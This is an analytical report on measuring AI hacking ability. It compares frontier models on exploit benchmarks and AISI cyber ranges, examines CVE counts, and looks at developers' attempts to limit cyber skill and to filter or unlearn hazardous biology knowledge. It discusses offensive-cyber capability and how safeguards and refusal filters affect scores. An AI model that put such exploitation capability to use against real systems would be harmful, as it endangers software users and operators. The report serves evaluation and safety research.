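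On the Cyber-ECI, the version of Mythos Preview that Anthropic gave to partners in April was 7 months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval from 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was 3 months ahead, with an interval from 1 to 5. Both intervals include uncertainty about the trend itself, so their overlap doesn't mean the two models might be equally good. ExploitBench compared them directly and found a large gap.

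### Why an earlier estimate found almost no jump

*How good is Mythos?* had reached a very different conclusion about a month earlier. It estimated that Mythos Preview was 0.75 months ahead of the cyber trend and GPT-5.5 was 1.36 months ahead. Even the 90th percentile for Mythos Preview, 2.6 months, is below the bottom of Epoch AI's interval.

The difference arises partly because the post relied on AISI's first results, which came from an early checkpoint of the model with hacking ability close to GPT-5.5's. AISI reported the newer checkpoint's successes on the Cooling Tower range too late for the post. Epoch AI couldn't count them either, because its index uses the average number of steps completed and AISI hadn't reported that average for Cooling Tower. The index may slightly understate the newer checkpoint's ability.

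The post also treated CyberGym as its strongest evidence against a large jump, since Mythos Preview scored 83.1% and GPT-5.5 81.8%, both almost exactly on trend. This evidence is weaker if CyberGym can no longer separate strong models. Epoch AI suspects it can't, because Anthropic reported that frontier models crash the target at least 95% of the time when any flaw counts. In many apparent failures, the model may have triggered a flaw other than the intended one. Two models with very different skills could therefore both score a little over 80%.

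The choice of tests mattered too. Epoch AI says much of Mythos Preview's lead comes from ExploitGym, ExploitBench, AISI's ranges and SCONE-Bench. The post used only one of these, AISI's ranges. It also combined its tests by taking the median lead, which ignores how large the lead is on the tests where a model does best. If a model were on trend on four tests and a year ahead on three, its median lead would be zero.

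Epoch AI's estimate is the better guide to exploitation because it uses the right checkpoint and tests on which the best models still had room to improve. It is a less certain measure of how unusual the jump was. Most earlier models scored close to zero on ExploitGym, and scores that low can't show how quickly the models were improving, so the calculation depends heavily on the shape of the fitted curve.

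The size of the lead also depends on how each model is dated. Both analyses date Mythos Preview from April 7, when Anthropic announced it, but most other models from their general release. Developers often finish a model weeks or months before releasing it. If Anthropic had announced the same model two months later, its lead would have been two months shorter. Part of a 7-month lead may therefore reflect an early announcement.

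### Subtracting general improvement

Being 7 months ahead in cyber doesn't show that a model is unusually good at hacking. If it were also 7 months ahead in everything else, its capability profile would be ordinary for such a strong model. To find out whether hacking jumped by itself, one has to subtract the model's lead in general ability:

$$\text{specific lead} = \text{months ahead in cyber} - \text{months ahead in general ability}$$

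Mythos Preview's general lead is disputed. Anthropic calculated its own version of the ECI from a different set of benchmarks and published a chart that showed Mythos Preview 5 to 7 months ahead of previous models. *How good is Mythos?* objected that the chart contained only Anthropic's models. It used Epoch AI's public code and the benchmark scores Anthropic had released to estimate a general index of 160.35, about 1 month ahead of models from all developers. Replacing SWE-bench Verified with the harder SWE-bench Pro and adding a few other tests gave 161.5, or 2 months ahead. Converting Anthropic's index directly to Epoch AI's scale gave 161. The table subtracts each general lead from Epoch AI's estimate of a 7-month lead in cyber.

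| Measure of general ability | General lead | Left over in cyber |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's index, Anthropic models only | 5–7 months | 0–2 months |
| Anthropic's index converted to Epoch AI's scale | 1.6 months | 5.4 months |
| Epoch AI's benchmarks | 1 month | 6 months |
| The same, with SWE-bench Pro and other changes | 2 months | 5 months |

Hacking hardly stands out with Anthropic's figure, but with any of the others, most of the jump is specific to hacking. The first row isn't a fair comparison, because it subtracts a general lead over Anthropic's own models from a cyber lead over all developers' models. Anthropic's best public model before Mythos Preview, Claude Opus 4.6, had a general index of 155.0, while OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro had 158.6. When a developer that is behind its rivals catches up, its new model looks like a jump over its earlier ones even if the frontier has moved at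 its usual pace. Anthropic's figure would be appropriate only alongside a cyber trend that also used Anthropic's models alone.

The best estimate of the specific lead is therefore 5 or 6 months, but it is imprecise. The general lead of 1 month has a range of −1 to 3.7 months. If this is a 90% interval and the two errors are independent, the difference of 6 months has a range of roughly 1 to 12 months. Hacking probably did jump by more than general ability, but the jump could have been small or very large.

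GPT-5.5's lead is harder to interpret. It was 3 months ahead in cyber and about a month behind in general ability, which gives it a cyber-specific lead of 4 months. But the general trend is based on 13 record-setting models, five of which are OpenAI's expensive Pro versions, so the standard GPT-5.5 may look weaker against that trend than it should. Subtracting GPT-5.5 Pro's general lead instead would reduce the cyber-specific lead to a month and a half.

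General ability may not be the right thing to subtract, since hacking depends much more on programming than on mathematics. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) shows that nearly every generation of Claude has had a software index above its general index. Claude models have tended to score below their general index in mathematics, though Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 were within a point of it. A Claude model could therefore score higher on hacking than on general ability simply because it is good at programming.

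A comparison with software would test this. On SWE-bench Pro, Mythos Preview was about 3 months ahead of trend, so subtracting the software lead from the cyber lead, instead of the lead in general ability, leaves about 4 months. But one benchmark is weak evidence, and some of the software lead may come from memorised solutions. Anthropic's check put the median chance that Mythos Preview had memorised a solution at about 42%, though the post expresses doubt that this check is reliable. If memorisation did inflate the software score, the true software lead was smaller and more of the cyber lead remains unexplained.

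On more everyday tests, Mythos Preview was on trend at using a computer and scored below GPT-5.5 Pro at finding obscure information on the web (86.9% against 90.1%). These results are consistent with a larger jump in hacking than in ordinary work, but they do not show why. Anthropic might have trained the model specifically for exploitation, or a modest improvement at long programming tasks might have been enough to complete the last step of many exploits, where earlier models almost always failed.

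Open-weight models offer another rough check. AISI found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro matched the hacking ability of closed frontier models released 4 to 7 months before them. On Epoch AI's general index, GLM-5.2 was about 7 months behind the first model to reach its level, and DeepSeek V4-Pro was about 8.5 months behind. They were no further behind in hacking than in general ability, and possibly a little closer. The difference is small relative to the uncertainty in each general score, which is equivalent to nearly two months. But the comparison gives no sign that hacking skill requires a special method that only some developers have, at least at the level these models had reached by mid-2026.

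### What counts of reported flaws can show

Counting the software flaws that companies report seems to avoid the problems of benchmarks, because the flaws are real and the supply of difficult tasks can't run out. Epoch AI tracks entries in the public CVE database, where software makers and security researchers record vulnerabilities. By May 2026, reports of serious vulnerabilities from the 21 large organisations it follows had reached 3.6 times their 2025 level. Epoch AI later counted about 1,550 in June and 2,500 in July, compared with a monthly record of about 490 before Mythos Preview.

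The rise has continued, as Epoch AI's *Cyber vulnerabilities* shows for all reporting organisations, not just the 21.

| Month | High- and critical-severity reports |
|---|---|
| Monthly average, 2025 | 1,634 |
| January 2026 | 2,035 |
| March 2026 | 2,926 |
| April 2026 | 2,561 |
| May 2026 | 3,247 |
| July 2026 | 5,422 |
| October 2026 | 8,491 |

The increase was under way in March, before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, but Epoch AI notes that Anthropic had already been using the model to look for flaws. The database also dates each flaw by its publication, not its discovery. By May 22, Anthropic said that Mythos Preview had identified more than 10,000 serious flaws, many more than organisations had published. eWeek's *Anthropic Mythos Finds 23,019 Vulnerability Candidates as Patching Lags* reported more than twice as many suspected flaws. Some of October's reports could therefore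 describe flaws that a model found in spring.

Spending is a more serious problem. The number of flaws found depends on how good the searcher is and how much searching it does, and the database records only the total. Reports from the 21 organisations rose 3.6-fold between 2025 and May 2026. If spending on searches rose tenfold over the same period, the number of flaws found per dollar fell by nearly two-thirds. That could happen even with a much better model, because the easiest flaws are found first. If spending only doubled, the number found per dollar rose by 80%. No one has published the spending figures needed to show which case is right, but Anthropic's credits for the search were large, and OpenAI started a similar programme in May.

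Other evidence suggests that older models could already find many of these flaws. According to Epoch AI, the security startup AISLE claims that even some small open-weight models recognise several of the vulnerabilities Anthropic used to showcase Mythos Preview. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because recognising a flaw in a short piece of code is easier than finding it in a whole program. The curl result is more informative. Earlier AI tools had already searched curl's code, so the one minor flaw Mythos Preview found there shows what it could add. But curl is among the most thoroughly checked programs, so this result is weak evidence about software that has been examined less closely.

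A test with fixed tasks would be better than either. Anthropic has one based on OSS-Fuzz, a project that looks for flaws in open-source software, but hasn't made it public. Models must find a flaw themselves, and causing a crash is the lowest level of success. Mythos 5 caused a crash in 80% of cases, Mythos Preview in 76.7% and Claude Opus 4.8 in 61.5%. Mythos Preview's lead over Opus 4.8 is clear but much smaller than the gaps between models on ExploitBench. This fits Epoch AI's view that models improved mainly at exploiting flaws in the spring 2026 jump, and more modestly at finding them.

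## What happens when developers train less for a risky skill

The spring 2026 jump in hacking ability may have come from training specifically for hacking or from better programming, and scores from finished models can't show which. A developer could test this by leaving out the hacking training and keeping everything else the same. If hacking ability stays low while other skills rise, it can be separated from them. If it rises anyway, it is a by-product of the other training.

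With two otherwise identical copies of a new model, the share of the improvement that is a by-product would be

$$\text{by-product share} = \frac{S_{\text{without}}-S_{\text{old}}}{S_{\text{with}}-S_{\text{old}}}$$

where $S_{\text{old}}$ is the previous model's hacking score, and the other two are the scores of the new copies with and without hacking training. Suppose the previous model scored 20% and the new one scores 60% with hacking training. If the copy without it scores 50%, three-quarters of the gain is a by-product. If that copy scores 25%, only an eighth is.

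Anthropic says in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 that it did not deliberately train the model on cybersecurity tasks, and that any skill the model has there "likely comes from general improvements in capability". Without a second copy that did get this training, the closest substitute is to compare the model with its predecessor and a stronger model from the same developer.

### Claude Opus 4.7: trying to hold one skill back

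Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 on April 16, 2026, nine days after it announced Mythos Preview. It wanted to test new cyber safeguards on a less dangerous model before widely releasing anything like Mythos Preview. Anthropic also said it had "experimented with efforts to differentially reduce" the model's cyber capabilities during training, which means weakening those skills without weakening others. The announcement doesn't describe the method, and the word "experimented" doesn't make clear how much these efforts affected the final model.

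The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 makes a big leap in coding* gives the model's programming scores. *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, by the blogger thezvi, gives the cyber scores from Opus 4.7's system card. The table's last column shows how much of the gap between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview the new model closed.

| | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.7 | Mythos Preview | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Pro (programming) | 53.4% | 64.3% | 77.8% | 45% |
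| Cybench (hacking puzzles) | 96% | 96% | 100% | 0% |
| CyberGym (triggering known flaws) | 74% | 73% | 83% | None |
| Firefox 147, complete exploits | 0.8% | 1.2% | 72% | 1% |

In the Firefox test, Anthropic gives the model a collection of crashes that Opus 4.6 found in Firefox 147. The model has to turn one of them into a working exploit against the browser's JavaScript engine, which runs without its usual sandbox.

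Opus 4.7 closed nearly half the gap with Mythos Preview in programming but almost none of it in hacking, which at first sight suggests that the two skills are separable. It also improved at office work, but it is unclear by how much. Anthropic first reported a score of 80.6% on OfficeQA Pro, a test of reasoning about office documents, compared with 57.1% for Opus 4.6, then revised the Opus 4.7 score in May. Databricks, which created the test, said that Opus 4.7 made 21% fewer errors than Opus 4.6. If Opus 4.6 scored 57.1%, that would put Opus 4.7 at about 66%.

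The cyber scores are less flat than the table suggests. Cybench scores are already around 96%, so the test can't show much further improvement. On the Firefox test, Opus 4.7 made partial progress in 45.2% of attempts, about twice the 22.8% for Opus 4.6. It could still almost never finish the work, but it got much better at the early part, so whatever Anthropic did had not stopped the skill from improving.

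On CyberGym, the comparison depends on which Opus 4.6 score is used. Anthropic originally reported 66.6%, then raised that to 73.8% after changing the test settings to draw out more of the model's ability. Opus 4.7 scored about six points above the original figure but slightly below the revised one. Changing the settings raised the same model's score by 7.2 points, and any effect of the altered training could easily be smaller than that.

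Measuring the effect of the altered training would require a copy of Opus 4.7 trained without it. We can only guess how that copy would score, and the guess depends on which everyday measure stands in for general progress. If hacking skill had risen in step with SWE-bench Pro scores, Opus 4.7 would have scored about 78% on CyberGym and completed about 33% of the Firefox exploits. But SWE-bench Pro may overstate its general progress. Epoch AI's *Claude Opus 4.7* gives it a general index of 157, one point above Opus 4.6, while Mythos Preview was roughly five points above Opus 4.6 on the estimates available in May. On this index, Opus 4.7 covered only about a fifth of the gap between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, which lowers the expected scores to about 76% on CyberGym and 15% on the Firefox exploits.

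Even 15% is probably too high an estimate for a copy of Opus 4.7 trained without the intervention, because the rate of complete exploits doesn't rise in proportion to general ability but stays near zero until a model can manage every step. Claude Opus 4.8 was stronger than Opus 4.7 on nearly all of Anthropic's tests, yet it completed only 8.8% of the Firefox exploits. Without the intervention, Opus 4.7 might have scored only a few points higher than it did.

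Opus 4.7 improved at programming, but without a copy trained the usual way for comparison, we also can't tell whether it would have improved more had its developer not tried to limit the risky skill. That matters to any developer considering the same approach, since many of its customers pay for programming.

The altered training may also have changed how persistently the model works. The model scored low on ExploitGym largely because it abandoned tasks early. If Anthropic's changes to training caused this, prompting the model to keep going could reverse some of the apparent loss of skill.

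An everyday improvement still made Opus 4.7 more useful to hackers, in a way that none of the hacking benchmarks in the table would measure. Anthropic had made its vision much sharper so that it could read dense screenshots and diagrams. XBOW, a company that sells automated penetration testing (authorised attacks that look for weaknesses), reported that Opus 4.7 scored 98.5% on its visual acuity test, up from 54.5% for Opus 4.6. XBOW's chief executive said the company could now use the model for a class of work where it had been unable to use Opus 4.6.

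### Claude Opus 5: no deliberate cyber training

Anthropic intentionally avoided training its next models, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, on cyber tasks, according to its announcement of Opus 5, quoted in Willison (2026). Both still improved at hacking. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.8 reports that the model was somewhat more capable than Opus 4.7 on most cyber tests with safeguards off, and performed comparably with them on. Opus 5, released on July 24, improved far more.

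The next table uses scores from the Opus 5 system card, all measured with the safeguards off. Mythos 5 was Anthropic's strongest hacking model at the time.

| Test | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5 | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSS-Fuzz: found a flaw and caused at least a crash | 38.5% | 79.4% | 80% | 99% |
| OSS-Fuzz: highest level of control, out of about 830 targets | 0 | 4 | 13 | 31% |
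| Firefox 147: at least partial progress | 68.8% | 87.2% | 90.0% | 87% |
| Firefox 147: complete exploit | 8.8% | 52.4% | 88.4% | 55% |
| ExploitBench: average achievements out of 16, with reminders | 5.56 | 10.14 | 10.80 | 87% |
| ExploitBench: complete exploits in 410 attempts | 2 | 99 | 132 | 75% |
| CyScenarioBench: multi-stage attacks | 24.4% | 33.7% | 47.0% | 41% |

Anthropic says Opus 5 nearly matches Mythos 5 at finding flaws but is well behind at exploiting them. That is a fair comparison with Mythos 5, but readers could miss how much exploitation improved. The share of attempts that produced a complete Firefox exploit rose from less than one in eleven to more than half. On ExploitBench, Opus 5 averaged slightly more achievements than Lee and Brumley had measured for Mythos Preview, which had held a striking lead on that test two months earlier. Anthropic gave each attempt up to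 12 hours instead of the usual five, so the comparison isn't exact. Even so, Opus 5 had roughly caught up with Mythos Preview, the model behind the spring jump, without any deliberate cyber training.

The evidence on finding flaws comes almost entirely from OSS-Fuzz. Anthropic also cites the Firefox test, but that test gives the model crashes that Opus 4.6 had already found, so partial progress is an early stage of exploiting a flaw, not finding one. The OSS-Fuzz comparison uses a score of 38.5% for Opus 4.8, but an earlier published figure was 61.5%. The two add up to 100, so one of them may be the share of targets on which the model failed. If 61.5% is right, Opus 5's gain over Opus 4.8 is 18 points instead of 41. If 38.5% is right, Mythos Preview's lead over Opus 4.8 at finding flaws was 38 points instead of 15, and discovery improved more in spring than it seemed.

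AISI tested an early version of Opus 5 on its cyber ranges, simulated networks that a model attacks in many connected steps, and Anthropic reprints the findings. Opus 5 completed one range, The Last Ones, in 8 of 10 attempts. AISI calls this comparable to Mythos 5 and Mythos Preview, which is right for so few attempts, because a model with a true success rate of 60% would succeed at least 8 times about 17% of the time.

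Opus 5's results on the other two ranges were mixed. Doing Life is a newer range that resembles The Last Ones but adds basic defences, including anti-virus software on every machine. No model had completed it. Opus 5 reached step 22 of 23, one further than either Mythos model, though it completed fewer steps on average. It didn't finish Cooling Tower, the industrial range, but on average it completed more steps than Mythos 5 and fewer than Mythos Preview.

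AISI concluded that the three models are about equally able to attack a small, weakly defended company network from the inside. Such an attack relies on outdated software, configuration errors and reused passwords, and much of the difficulty is in exploring methodically and keeping track of a long job. Anthropic reports that Opus 5's largest general gains were in agentic coding, computer use and long-horizon knowledge work, and these gains would probably carry over to this kind of attack.

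On CyScenarioBench, which also tests connected attacks, Opus 5 closed less than half the gap to Mythos 5. The benchmark's simulated companies have employees with varying security awareness and monitoring that responds to the attacker, whereas AISI's ranges record alarms without acting on them. Opus 5 may perform less well when the target reacts, but Anthropic ran only nine of the benchmark's challenges, too few to be confident of this.

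### How far the by-product claim holds

Opus 5 is good evidence that a model can become much better at hacking without deliberate hacking practice, but it isn't evidence about a model that never encountered the subject. Anthropic trained Opus 5 on public web pages, which discuss security at length, and trained it heavily on programming, which includes finding and fixing faults. The training data also contained text written by other models, and if those models were skilled at hacking, Opus 5 may have learned some of the skill from that text. The claim that Opus 5 wasn't deliberately trained to hack also relies on Anthropic's own account, and a developer has reason to prefer that explanation for a dangerous skill.

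The results also can't show that cyber training adds nothing. Testing that would require a second copy of Opus 5 that was also trained on cyber tasks. Mythos 5 is a poor substitute because it may differ from Opus 5 in size and in much of its training besides cyber tasks. If Mythos 5 is better at very long and difficult problems, it would lead on complete exploits even if neither model had practised them.

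*Claude Opus 5*, by thezvi, reports that Opus 5 was close to Mythos 5 on ExploitGym when both had two hours but fell behind when both had six. Mythos 5 may be more persistent on any hard task, or it may know more exploit techniques to try once the obvious ones fail. Giving both models six hours on equally difficult programming problems would help distinguish these explanations. If Mythos 5 pulled ahead by a similar amount there, its lead in exploitation would look much less specific to hacking.

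The gap remained in September, when Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.1 substantially outperforms Opus 5 on almost all its cyber tests, including OSS-Fuzz. Leaving out cyber training may therefore keep a model behind the developer's strongest cyber model, but Opus 5 still surpassed Opus 4.8 and, on some tests, came close to Mythos 5. For that reason, Anthropic gave Opus 5 much the same default cyber safeguards as Claude Fable 5, its most capable generally available model. The one exception is that anyone may use Opus 5 to look for flaws in source code, which helps programmers write more secure software.

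### Models tuned for cyber work

The reverse experiment is to train a general model further for security work, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.5-Cyber. If its hacking scores rose well above the base model's while its everyday scores stayed the same, targeted training would have added hacking skill that general ability had not provided.

Refusals can distort a comparison between a specialised model and the public one. On ExploitGym, OpenAI's default filters alone cut GPT-5.5's successes from 120 to zero. A specialised version that had learned nothing new but refused less would therefore look much more skilled than the public product. Both models have to run without filters, in the same harness and with the same budget. The revision of Opus 4.6's CyberGym score suggests that a specialised model could gain six or seven points from the settings alone.

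If a specialised model exploits more flaws, everyday tests can also help explain why. It may have learned exploit techniques, or the extra training may have made it better at long programming jobs of every kind. Only the second would raise its scores on everyday programming tests too.

### Leaving hazardous biology out of the training data

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several models from scratch, with the only intended difference being whether the training text included documents about hazardous biology. The models had the same design and were trained on the same amount of text, 550 billion tokens. They are small by current standards, with 6.9 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in which a model stores what it learns.

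The filter worked in two stages. A program first searched each document for terms that a language model had extracted from 24,453 scientific papers on hazardous topics. Documents with fewer than two of these terms, about 92% of the total, went straight into the training data. The rest went to a small classifier, which had learned from expert-labelled examples to tell hazardous documents from ordinary biology. The classifier used less than 1% as much computing as the model's training.

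The researchers tested two strengths of filtering. The stronger version skipped the classifier and discarded every document with two or more listed terms, which removed 8.4% of the main training text and 9.4% of the text in a final stage that emphasises high-quality and specialised material. The weaker version used the classifier in that final stage and removed 5.0% of that stage's text.

The unfiltered model scored about 50% on the biology questions of WMDP, a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge. Guessing would score 25%, but always choosing the longest answer scores 46%. A filtered model could use this pattern to score well without the relevant knowledge, which would make the filter seem to have failed. O'Brien and colleagues therefore dropped the questions that three other models could answer from the options alone, which left 868. They also made a version of 1,076 questions that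 doesn't show the model the options together, and scored each answer separately by the probability the model assigns to it.

The filtered models did no better than chance on that second version. On the multiple-choice questions, they scored below the unfiltered model but still did somewhat better than guessing, possibly because a model can learn general tactics for choosing among options. Performance outside biology did not appear to decline overall. The tests covered 53 non-biology subjects in MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, as well as everyday common sense and the ability to follow a long passage.

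These models support the view that hazardous knowledge can be separated from general ability, at least at this scale. Ren and colleagues had found that the two rise together very closely across 26 chat models, but developers had trained those models on much the same mixture of text. When O'Brien and colleagues changed the mixture, hazardous knowledge fell and general ability stayed the same.

A comparable filter for hacking would probably do more damage to a model's other skills. Documents on hazardous biology use a distinctive vocabulary, so a list of words can find most of them. But much of what a model needs to exploit software appears in ordinary code, bug reports and manuals, and a filter broad enough to remove it would also reduce the model's programming skill a good deal.

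### The cost to harmless biology

The finding of no decline applies to capabilities outside biology. O'Brien and colleagues chose to filter too much rather than too little, and their strong filter clearly removed some harmless biology material. It discarded any document containing at least two listed terms, and a word such as "pathogen" appears in medical textbooks, public health advice and histories of epidemics.

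To check for this kind of damage, the researchers tested high-school and college biology separately. They left out virology and medical genetics because those subjects overlap too much with the hazardous questions. This makes sense for measuring unrelated knowledge, but useful answers are most likely to be lost in virology. If a nurse asked how a virus spreads through a ward, the answer would draw on the documents that the filter targets. The model could give the nurse a worse answer even if its high-school biology score didn't change.

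Filtered models lose knowledge more than they lose the ability to use information they are given. O'Brien and colleagues wrote new questions based on 1,000 abstracts of biology papers and tested the models with and without the abstract attached. The filtered models answered well when given the abstract, which shows they could still use a technical passage on a subject left out of their training.

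Filtering offers less protection when a model has web search, because the model can look up what it was never taught. The researchers point out that a person could usually run the same search without a model. They also suggest that a company that keeps its model on its own servers could preserve harmless uses by connecting the model to a database of sensitive biology only for verified researchers.

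Filtering also removes facts, while the more worrying biology tests measure troubleshooting and planning. O'Brien and colleagues trained their models for short questions and answers, not as chatbots or agents, so the results don't show whether a filtered frontier model could work out missing steps from general science. A small model probably can't make up for a missing fact, but a much larger one with strong knowledge of chemistry and cell biology might reconstruct some of what was removed.

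### Removing knowledge afterwards

Developers can try to remove knowledge from a model after training, using methods called unlearning. O'Brien and colleagues used one such method, circuit breaking, for comparison. It trains small additions to the network to preserve the model's internal activity on harmless text while making its activity on hazardous text unrelated to what it was before, so that the model can no longer use its hazardous knowledge.

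Circuit breaking and filtering did about equally well on test scores. Circuit breaking lowered multiple-choice scores on hazardous biology more, while filtering lowered scores more when the model couldn't compare the options. Both had only minor effects on general tests. Unlike filtered models, models treated with circuit breaking failed to answer hazardous questions even when given the relevant abstract. Circuit breaking was therefore the stronger barrier to misuse in this test, but it would also hinder legitimate researchers more, because the model couldn't discuss a paper they had just supplied.

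Other unlearning methods do more harm to abilities that developers want to keep. O'Brien and colleagues decided against one prominent technique partly because earlier studies had found that it made models less fluent and weakened unrelated abilities. Models can also relearn removed knowledge, though models trained on filtered data did so much more slowly than models treated after training.

The researchers also had Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrite the hazardous papers with incorrect content, then mixed the false versions into the last stage of training. This often raised the filtered models' scores on hazardous biology, though the researchers had expected it to lower scores further than filtering alone had. False biology can't have taught them the right answers, so O'Brien and colleagues suspect that the models learned enough of the subject's style to guess better. If so, tests of hazardous knowledge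 partly measure familiarity with that style.

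## Reading one model's published results: GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026, with a table of 40 scores. The announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, compares the model with several rivals and with GPT-5.6 Sol, previously OpenAI's strongest model for cyber work. The table is a good example because it covers office work, programming, science and hacking, and because outside organisations have also tested both OpenAI models.

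### Sorting the scores

OpenAI's headings don't separate everyday tasks from risky ones, so readers have to sort the tests themselves. Thirteen of the tests cover computer use, web research, business software, design, data analysis and programming, and count as everyday or paid work. Six others are academic, and five measure hacking.

OpenAI lists three biology and medicinal chemistry tests under "Science and Health", but they fit better under dual-use. It gives no scores for Anthropic's Claude Fable models on these tests because those models refuse most of the questions. The table has no persuasion test, so it can't support conclusions about persuasion.

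The other 13 rows don't fit the comparison. GPT-5.6 Sol has no score on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions. The score for reading sheet music isn't a share of tasks solved. Six alignment rows measure propensity instead of capability. Two composite indices mix several kinds of task, and two tests of handling very long texts don't belong to any one kind of work. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, Astra's score depends heavily on the harness.

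### From percentages to log-odds

Astra's score rose by 21 percentage points on OpenAI's database migration tasks and by 33.5 on a test of recently disclosed browser flaws. Percentage points are a poor way to compare the two gains, because a point is harder to win near 0% or 100% than in the middle. Log-odds allow for this. If $p_S$ is Sol's score and $p_A$ is Astra's, the gain is

$$\Delta = \ln\frac{p_A}{1-p_A}-\ln\frac{p_S}{1-p_S}.$$

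On database migration, Sol scored 42.7% and Astra 63.9%:

$$\Delta = \ln\frac{0.639}{0.361}-\ln\frac{0.427}{0.573} = 0.571-(-0.294) = 0.87.$$

The odds of success therefore rose by a factor of $e^{0.87}$, or about 2.4. On the recent browser flaws, Sol scored 5.5% and Astra 39.0%:

$$\Delta = \ln\frac{0.390}{0.610}-\ln\frac{0.055}{0.945} = -0.447-(-2.844) = 2.40.$$

That is an elevenfold rise in the odds. But according to a footnote, Sol's 5.5% was an artefact of the test's 300-turn limit, and Sol scored 11.5% when it ran into fewer limits. With the 11.5% score, the gain falls by a third to 1.59, and the odds rise about fivefold.

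The next table gives the gain on each of the 27 sorted tests, using 11.5% for Sol on the recent flaws.

| Group | Gain in log-odds, from smallest to largest | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Everyday and paid work | DeepSWE 0.07, design 0.10, BrowseComp 0.13, FrontierCode Extended 0.17, FrontierCode Main 0.23, Agents' Last Exam 0.23, OSWorld 2.0 0.32, data science 0.46, Terminal-Bench 0.84, database migration 0.87, AutomationBench 1.16, ScreenSpot-Pro 1.34, BenchCAD 1.55 | 0.32 |
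| Academic | HealthBench Professional 0.12, GPQA 0.31, ARC-AGI-2 0.43, ARC-AGI-1 0.52, Terminal-Bench Science 1.84, FrontierMath Tier 4 2.12 | 0.48 |
| Biology and chemistry | LifeSciBench 0.02, MedChemBench 0.08, GeneBench Pro 0.21 | 0.08 |
| Hacking | SEC-Bench Pro 0.44, ExploitGym 0.53, recent browser flaws 1.59, SRE-Bench 1.76, ExploitBench (no finite value) | 1.59 |

Astra's typical gain in hacking was much larger than its typical gain in everyday work, but it barely improved in biology and chemistry. A single figure for all "risky skills" would hide how unevenly they improved.

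The ranges overlap a good deal, though. Astra gained more on AutomationBench, a test of business workflows, than on ExploitGym. Its largest finite gains among these 27 tests were in mathematics and scientific computing.

Gains in log-odds also aren't fully comparable across tests, because tests differ in slope, as they do in the Epoch Capabilities Index. Dividing a gain in log-odds by a test's slope converts it to index points. If the browser test had ARC-AGI's slope of 0.21, its gain of 1.59 would represent 7.6 index points. If database migration had WeirdML's slope of 0.08, its gain of 0.87 would represent 10.8 points, and the everyday gain would be larger. The slopes of these two tests are unknown, so the table is only weak evidence about any single pair of tests, though it is good evidence of a pattern across many.

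### Choosing a measure of general progress

Whether Astra's hacking gains look exceptional depends on how much the model improved overall, and the general indices differ on that. Astra came first on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Artificial Analysis (2026) scored it 53 on version 4.3 of its Intelligence Index, tied for first with Claude Fable 5.1 and six points above its predecessor, Sol. But OpenAI's table uses the older version 4.1.1, on which Astra scored 61.2, barely above Sol's 60.9 and behind Claude Fable 5.1, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5.

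Astra scored 57.2% on Humanity's Last Exam with tools, well below Fable 5.1's 65.0%. An index that gave this kind of question more weight would rank Astra even lower.

The next table shows how many of the five hacking test scores rose by more than each possible yardstick. Treating an index score as a success rate is only roughly accurate.

| Yardstick | Gain in log-odds | Hacking tests that gained more |
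|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis index, version 4.1.1 | 0.01 | 5 of 5 |
| Artificial Analysis index, version 4.3 | 0.24 | 5 of 5 |
| Database migration | 0.87 | 3 of 5 |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | 2.12 | 1 of 5 |

Comparing hacking with mathematics would make Astra look like an ordinary all-round improvement, while using version 4.1.1 would make it look like a specialised hacker. Programming is a more sensible comparison than either, because hacking depends on it. Hacking looks exceptional against the median gain of 0.23 on the five programming tests, but the individual gains range from 0.07 to 0.87. The largest were on database migration and Terminal-Bench, where the model must complete a series of connected steps in a working computer system, as it must in hacking. Part of the hacking gain may therefore reflect better performance on long technical jobs, which a median across all programming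 tests would miss.

### One model, several scores

OpenAI's table gives Astra 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that this score came from a "Provider Adapter" harness that rival developers can't use, and that Astra scored 62.7% in the neutral Standard harness. Switching harnesses changes the score by 6.4 in log-odds, three times Astra's largest finite gain over Sol on the 27 sorted tests.

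Both scores are legitimate, but they are useful for different purposes. OpenAI says its settings better match how the model performs in practice, so 99.9% may be the better guide to what a customer gets. The 62.7% score is fairer for comparing Astra with Claude Opus 5, which scored 30.2% without OpenAI's adapter.

Astra's scores also depend on its effort setting. In a later version of its index, Artificial Analysis scored Astra at 57 at maximum effort and 43 at low effort. That 14-point spread is more than twice the gap between Astra and Sol on version 4.3. OpenAI reports each model's best score at any effort setting, which shows what the model can do but not what most people get when they ask for help with a spreadsheet. On FrontierCode, OpenAI also gave Astra extra written guidance on producing clean code.

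On OSWorld 2.0, the test of long desktop tasks, Astra's 72.6% is a partial-credit score on the tasks that work offline, so it can't be compared with Opus 4.8's whole-task score of 20.6%. It can be compared with Sol's 65.7%, which is the same kind of score. Astra was also faster in OpenAI's simulation, taking about 40 minutes per task, compared with 75 for Sol.

Results from Artificial Analysis show that an outside tester's set-up can change the measured gains considerably. On Artificial Analysis's version of AutomationBench, Astra scored 69% and Sol 60%, a gain of 0.39, compared with 1.16 in OpenAI's table. On DeepSWE, a programming test, Astra scored slightly higher than Sol in OpenAI's results but lower in Artificial Analysis's, 68% to 72%.

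Astra also did worse than Sol on Artificial Analysis' version of GDPval, a test of professional office work, by about 45 Elo points. On the usual Elo scale, that means winning about 44% of head-to-head comparisons. Astra took 24 turns per task and Sol took 45, so Astra may have done less checking and polishing. On longer office projects with thousands of source files, Astra scored about 90 points higher than Sol, which means winning about 63% of comparisons. OpenAI's table includes neither result, so readers who relied on it alone would miss Astra's lower score on a broad test of everyday work.

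### A perfect score and a harder test

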